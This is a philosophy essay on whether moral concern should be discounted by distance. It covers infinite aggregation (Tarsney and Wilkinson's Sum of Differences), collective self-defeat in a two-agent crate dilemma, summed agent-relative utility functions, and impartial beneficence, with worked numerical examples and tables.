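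The hotel example shows the flaw in this argument. Expansionism makes order matter only when infinitely many guests move, and it does not imply that the guest in room 2 counts for less than the guest in room 1. Someone can accept that infinite rearrangements are strange and still deny that any person has less moral weight than another.

The same difficulty affects Enright's favourite example, limit-discounted utilitarianism, which Jonsson and Voorneveld developed in 2018. This method calculates the discounted difference between two worlds and then lets the discount rate shrink to zero. Suppose one row goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If each person has 90% of the weight of the one before, the first row is ahead by 0.53. At 99% it is ahead by 0.503, and the lead approaches a half as the rate shrinks, so the first row is better. But the difference between giving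 1 unit to the first person and giving it to the thousandth approaches zero, so the two gifts are equally good. The method uses a discount as a tool for calculation and ends up giving everyone the same weight. Enright concedes that one may reasonably ask how this differs from not discounting at all.

In his blog post *My Dissertation*, Enright answers the question of whether he really believes his thesis by remarking that much of philosophy consists of finding a position so narrow that hardly anyone has argued for it.

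Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, defend the opposing view that we can extend impartial sums to infinite worlds. They begin with a principle they call Sum of Differences. To compare two worlds, we subtract the value in one from the value in the other at each location and add up the differences, rather than totalling each world separately.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
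|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, so world A is better, although both totals are infinite. The principle applies only when the order of addition doesn't affect the result, which prevents the manager's trick of improving the hotel by moving guests. It satisfies Pareto, satisfies Anonymity for finitely many exchanges, and gives every location the same weight. It is also explicit, so Enright overstates Zame's theorem when he takes it to rule out even incomplete rankings of this kind. However, the principle can't compare 1, 0, 1, 0, ... with 0, 1, 0, 1, ...

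This is enough for the woman in Leeds, because the people she can't affect cancel out even in an infinite universe, so infinitarian paralysis alone gives her no reason to discount.

Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the principle to uncertain outcomes by comparing the chance of each level of welfare at each location. If an act changes those chances at only finitely many locations, we can ignore all the others, even if the act changes what happens at infinitely many of them in ways nobody can predict. For example, her donation might affect which brains form by chance after the stars have died, but she has no evidence that it makes any particular brain more likely.

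Cases in which we can predict an effect on infinitely many people are harder. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, in which case reducing the risk of human extinction makes infinitely many lives more likely. Raising the chance of an infinite happy population from 50% to 51% is clearly an improvement under Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle. But they accept that other infinite effects may leave two options impossible to compare, and that when we can compare them, any chance of an infinite improvement should outweigh every finite concern. Russell wanted to avoid this last conclusion. Tarsney and Wilkinson think extending impartial sums has real drawbacks, but not ones severe enough to justify abandoning the project. Wilkinson's thesis, *Infinite aggregation* (2021), likewise argues that we needn't give up adding welfare even if the universe is infinite.

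Discounting appeals more to someone who wants a single theory that covers every risky choice and never lets a tiny chance of infinite good dominate. In *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026), Jacob Nebel argues that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. Nebel works in the tradition of the economist John Harsanyi, which starts from what is good for each individual. The unequal concern could arise from a weighted sum, since infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite number. But nothing about the people seems to determine who should get the larger weights. Nebel concludes that, on this approach, value must be agent-relative.

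## Whose sphere? One utility function and many centres

A discount for distance needs a point to measure distance from, and so far that point has usually been an agent. A utility function for the whole universe, however, is meant to rank complete histories of the world without taking anyone's position, and a complete description of the universe does not mark any place as "here".

Weights can vary over time without having a centre. Exponential discounting is time-consistent, so it gives the same ranking whichever year is "now". But at 1.5% a year, someone who lived 1,000 years ago would count for about three million times as much as we do. The spatial equivalent would be a weight that rose steadily in one direction, say towards Andromeda, and it is hard to think of a reason to favour any direction. A weighting that favours no place and no direction has to give everyone the same weight.

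Someone who wants to keep the discount could give each agent her own utility function, add all the functions together, or choose one centre for everybody.

### Letting each agent keep her own centre

Ada in Lagos and Luis in Lima each give half weight to anyone across the ocean. Suppose each has a crate of medicine for a disease that is more common in the other's city, so the crate would add 10 units of welfare at home or 16 in the other city. They can't communicate. The table shows how each values the results.

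| | Luis keeps his crate | Luis sends his crate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada keeps her crate** | Ada 15, Luis 15 | Ada 26, Luis 13 |
| **Ada sends her crate** | Ada 13, Luis 26 | Ada 24, Luis 24 |

Whatever Luis does, Ada's total is 2 higher if she keeps her crate, and the same is true for him. So both keep their crates and end up with 15 each, although each would have had 24 if both had sent them. This outcome is worse by their own standards as well as by an impartial one.

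In general, suppose a crate does *b* units of good at home and *B* across the ocean, and each person gives people across the ocean a weight of *w*. Each person keeps their crate if *b* is greater than *wB*, but both would be better off if both sent theirs when *B* is greater than *b*. The problem therefore arises when *B* is between *b* and *b*/*w*. If *b* is 10, that range is 10 to 20 with a weight of a half, and 10 to 1,000 with a weight of a hundredth. If both people were impartial, *w* would be 1 and the problem could not arise.

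In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if each person achieves their own aims less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. This can happen when a theory gives different agents different aims. In Parfit's most extreme example, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both put their own children first, they save two children instead of six. Parfit accepts that parents who love their children may be unable to do otherwise, and thinks it is better on the whole that they love them. But he doesn't excuse governments in the same way, since they ought to be able to stop favouring their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country. The excuse applies even less to discounting for distance between strangers,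 since no love depends on it.

Parfit doesn't think such cases refute the theory that each person should pursue her own interests, because that theory is about individual rationality. But on most views, morality is about how we should all act, so a moral theory should not fail when everyone follows it. He proposes that in these cases people should do what achieves everyone's aims better, if enough others will do the same. "Enough" means the smallest number at which those who cooperate do better than if nobody had. For Ada and Luis, the number is two, since someone who sent a crate alone would end up with only 13.

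If they could talk, they wouldn't need to revise their theory. Each could promise to send a crate if the other did, and each would prefer the resulting 24 to 15. But the people who get the least weight under a discount are often the hardest to make a deal with. Kaarelh suggests that trade may be impossible between agents who live at different times, and agents in different galaxies would need millions of years to exchange promises.

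Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, adapts Parfit's solution to theories on which each agent should bring about the outcome that is best relative to her. Under the revised theories, every agent in a case like this one ranks the outcome in which all cooperate above every outcome in which not all do. Ada would then have to rank the outcome she values at 24 above the one she values at 26, and no weighting by distance can produce that ranking. Hammerton's solution may well be right for agent-relative theories in general, but it helps the discounter only by replacing her discount wherever it causes this problem. Hammerton also cites several philosophers who think common-sense morality already contains rules that prevent self-defeat, but a bare discount formula has no such rules.

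### What "better" would mean

Suppose both crates could go to the same city. Ada thinks it would be better if Lagos got both, and Luis thinks it would be better if Lima did. If moral truths are the same for everyone, they can't both be right, but nothing about either of them suggests which one is wrong.

G. E. Moore made a similar objection to egoism in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that if the egoist's happiness is good in itself, everyone has an equal reason to promote it, and if it isn't, the egoist has no reason to promote it either. Moore thought that adding "for him" to "good" only caused confusion. If every egoist is right that his own happiness is the sole good, an immense number of different things are each the only good thing.

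An agent-relative theorist can answer that Ada and Luis don't disagree about what anyone should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes agent-relativism from appraiser-relativism, the view that the same moral judgement can be true when one person makes it and false when another does. "Ada has more reason to help Lagos" can be true no matter who says it, including Luis. The rule behind it is also universal, since it applies to everyone with an ocean on one side of them. Anna and Christoph, in their high-speed dispute over a carrot, could likewise agree about each other's duties.

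This removes the contradiction from claims about duties, but a utility function ranks outcomes, so the theorist must call one outcome "better relative to Ada" and another "better relative to Luis". *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (Schroeder 2007) challenges this idea. "Better relative to Ada" can't mean "better for Ada", because she gains nothing when a stranger across town recovers. If it is a technical term, we can't assume it has the appeal of the ordinary thought that people should make things better. The theorist could avoid the problem by talking only about duties, but then she would no longer have a utility function for the universe.

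### Adding up everyone's function

We could instead try to get one function by adding up all the agents' functions. Kaarelh writes agent *i*'s utility as the sum of everyone's welfare *x*, each multiplied by the weight *w* that *i* gives that person:

*u*_*i* = Σ_*j* *w*_*ij* *x*_*j*

Adding this up over all agents and collecting the terms for each person gives

Σ_*i* *u*_*i* = Σ_*j* (Σ_*i* *w*_*ij*) *x*_*j*

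The number in brackets is person *j*'s new weight, which is the sum of the weights that all agents, including herself, give her. Suppose three people stand in a row and weight halves with each step.

| | Weight of the left person | Weight of the middle person | Weight of the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left person's function | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Middle person's function | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right person's function | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
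| **Sum** | **1.75** | **2** | **1.75** |

The middle person counts for more because she has more people close to her. If the three stood in a ring, each would be one step from the other two, so all would have a weight of 2.

In an infinite space with people spread evenly through it, everyone would also have the same weight. For an exponential discount with length *L* and ρ people per unit of volume, that weight is 8πρ*L*³, which is also the total weight that one agent gives everybody. Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of any two outcomes that affect finitely many people, so the sum over all agents doesn't discount for distance, even though each agent does.

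Where people are unevenly spread, the sum gives more weight to those in crowds. Suppose villagers give each other full weight and give nobody else any. Each person in a village of 1,000 has a weight of 1,000, while a hermit has only the weight of 1 that he gives himself. One villager's headache would count as worse than the same headache in each of 999 hermits. If two villages of 500 merged, each villager's weight would double, and so would the value of their happiness, even if nobody felt any different.

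The effect on discounting for time is stranger, because the sum can reverse it. Suppose each generation gives itself a weight of 1, the next generation a half, the one after that a quarter, and past generations nothing. The first generation gets a total weight of 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75, and later generations approach 2. Although every generation favours the near future over the far future, their sum gives more weight to later generations than to the first. Beard and Kaczmarek's argument for favouring the present began from the same fact, that later people have more generations to care about them.

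The main argument for adding up individual utilities is a theorem by Harsanyi. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the theorem shows that moral evaluation must follow the total of the utility numbers assigned by each individual, but leaves open what those numbers mean. Adding them up gives ordinary utilitarianism if they measure each person's welfare, but if they also include concern for other people, the total can rise even when people are worse off overall.

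In one of Kaarelh's examples, two parents are thinking of buying their child an expensive toy, which would raise the child's welfare by 10 units and lower each parent's by 9. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves, but not about the other parent. The purchase therefore raises each parent's utility by 1 and the selfish child's by 10. All three favour it, and the sum of their utilities rises by 12, even though total welfare falls by 8.

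Kaarelh also rejects Harsanyi's assumption that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them, when people's utilities include concern for others. Suppose ten people each care about a popular man as much as about themselves, while he cares about each of them a tenth as much as about himself. If he gains 1 unit and each of the ten loses 1, all eleven are indifferent, even though total welfare has fallen by 9.

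The sum can also reward selfishness. Suppose a selfish man lives with a woman who counts both of them equally. He gets a weight of 1 from himself and 1 from her, while she gets only the 1 she gives herself. This gap would widen if each agent had a single unit of concern to divide among everyone. The selfish man would keep his whole unit and get half of hers, so his weight would be 1.5 and hers 0.5. She would then count for a third as much as he does, instead of half. The change would, however, solve the problem of the merging villages, because each villager would have a weight of 1 before and after the merger.

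A better remedy is to leave people's concern for each other out of the sum. BLTC Research describes Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that a utilitarian calculation should ignore external preferences, because including them counts some people twice. But without external preferences, a sum of welfare gives everyone a weight of 1, and the agents' discounts no longer affect it.

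### Choosing one centre for everybody

The remaining option is to measure everyone's distance from one place, such as the Earth. This gives every agent the same function, but it fails a test that the Stanford Encyclopedia calls generality, which rules out principles that contain proper names. One could replace "the Earth" with a description, such as "the planet where intelligent life first appeared". But everyone's moral weight would then depend on a discovery in the history of biology, and the description might turn out to fit another planet.

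Every moral patient we know of lives on the Earth, which may make it seem a natural centre. But while that is true, a discount that starts at the Earth's surface and grows slowly with distance makes no difference. It matters only if people live elsewhere, and then they have as good a claim to the centre as we do. Suppose weight halves with every light year from the Earth, and a colony has grown up at Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light years away. Each colonist would have a weight of about 1/19. A doctor born there, with ten dying patients, would have to let them die if she could somehow save one person on Earth instead.

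The defender might say that choosing the Earth as the centre is a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich. But ships can navigate equally well from any meridian, whereas everyone has a reason to want moral weights centred close to home.

Measuring distance from whoever is deciding avoids having to choose a place as the centre, but it gives a different ranking for each decision-maker, as with Ada and Luis. It gives a single ranking only if there is a single decision-maker, such as a government that acts for a whole country. A government can justify favouring its citizens by the job they have given it. But that job doesn't depend on distance, since it covers citizens who live abroad and excludes foreigners just over the border.

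### A law that people with different centres can support

People can act together without agreeing on a centre. In Kaarelh's foreign-aid example, a rich citizen who gives $100 loses 1 unit of welfare, and the poor foreigner who receives it gains about 100.

Suppose a rich citizen gives herself a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of *w*. If she donates alone, her utility changes by 100*w* − 1. If a law makes all ten million rich citizens donate to as many poor people, the poor gain 10⁷ × 100 units, her fellow citizens lose about 10⁷ units, and she still loses 1. Her utility changes by about

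10⁹*w* − 10⁷*w* − 1

These formulas give the thresholds of one hundredth for donating alone and about one billionth for supporting the law.

| Her weight for everyone else | Change in her utility if she donates alone | Change if the law passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | +9 | +99 million |
| 1/1,000 | −0.9 | +990,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | −0.9999 | +989 |
| 1/10,000,000,000 | −1 | −0.9 |

A citizen in either of the middle rows refuses to donate but votes for the law, and these choices are consistent. Kaarelh guesses that many reasonable people are in this range, though wasteful taxation or inefficient government would weaken the case for the law. Like Ada and Luis, each of these citizens prefers everyone giving to nobody giving but would rather not give herself. Parfit recommends "inescapable taxation" for many cases of this kind.

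But the one-in-a-billion threshold depends on her giving compatriots and foreigners the same weight. Her concern drops sharply outside her own skin and is then perfectly flat, which is not how most people's concern is supposed to fall with distance. Suppose she gives her compatriots a weight of *v* and foreigners *w*. The law then raises her utility only if

10⁹*w* > 10⁷*v* + 1

If her compatriots have a weight of a tenth, the right-hand side is about a million, and *w* must exceed 1/1,000. With *w* at a millionth, she would oppose the law, because her compatriots' losses would count for a million units and the gains of the poor for only 1,000. Unless *v* is tiny, her own loss hardly matters, and she supports the law only if a foreigner has at least a hundredth of a compatriot's weight. At a ratio of 1/2,000, the lowest that Kopczuk and colleagues inferred from American aid policy, she would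 oppose it, and caring more about her compatriots would strengthen her opposition.

Kaarelh uses similar arithmetic to argue that democracies discount the future less than their citizens do. Suppose a voter would give up her life only to save at least 100,000 others, so that she gives each of them 1/100,000 of the weight she gives herself. In a country of a million people, the others together have about 10 times her weight, so their welfare affects her vote more than her own does. If she discounts strangers' futures less than hers, as Kaarelh thinks most people do, she will be more patient when she votes than in her private choices. This applies only when a law affects everyone about equally. Voting on a law that made only her stop smoking would be like making a private choice.

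### Raising concern for strangers

The law passes more easily if voters care more about foreigners, or less about their compatriots. Chappell has argued that impartiality should raise our concern for strangers to the level of our concern for friends, whereas critics often assume that it requires caring as little about friends as we do about strangers. *Overriding Virtue* (Chappell 2019) defends impartial beneficence, on which our reasons to help people favour saving many who are far away over a few nearby, but allows that morality may include other norms too.

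The argument starts from the fact that we usually come to care more about someone as we get to know her. What we learn is mostly about her rather than about ourselves, for example that she is funny, worries about her brother and can be hurt. These features already gave us reason to wish her well before we met her, so the best explanation of our earlier indifference is that we hadn't seen those reasons. The same is probably true of our indifference to strangers we will never meet. On this view, our sphere of concern is limited by what we know of other people, and its limits are not evidence about the people outside it.

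When only other people's welfare is at stake, giving everyone else a weight of 1 produces the same ranking as giving them all a weight of a thousandth, because only the ratios between weights matter. The woman in Leeds would pay for the five operations in Malawi either way. The choice of weight matters when she has to give something up herself. If her own weight is 1 and everyone else's is a thousandth, she should help only when the benefit is more than a thousand times her loss. If everyone's weight is 1, she should help whenever the benefit is greater than her loss.

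Chappell's explanation fits the experiments in which directness affected people's judgements and distance did not, since a live video can show a distant child's fear as clearly as standing beside her would. It fits family life less well. Parents usually love a newborn before they know much about her. A football coach may know a neighbour's daughter as well as his own, and admire her more, without loving her as much. These cases suggest that some of our concern responds to a relationship and not just to the other person's qualities. Chappell could accept this and say that parenthood adds reasons of its own to our reasons for helping anybody. But the claim that strangers deserve as much concern as friends would then hold only for beneficence.

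The psychology paper *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others* (2025) links endorsing impartiality to concern for other people that is both greater and more even. We would expect this if people who accept impartiality raise their concern for strangers instead of lowering it for friends. But the link doesn't show that accepting impartiality causes the difference, since generous people may simply find the principle attractive.

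Caring more about only some people can do harm, as it did when the parents bought the toy. If they had cared about each other as much as about the child, each would have weighed a loss of 18 against a gain of 10 and not bought it. Kaarelh points out that if everyone affected has to agree, one impartial person is enough to prevent such mistakes, because she will refuse anything that lowers total welfare. If Ada and Luis were both impartial, each would send their crate without needing a promise from the other.
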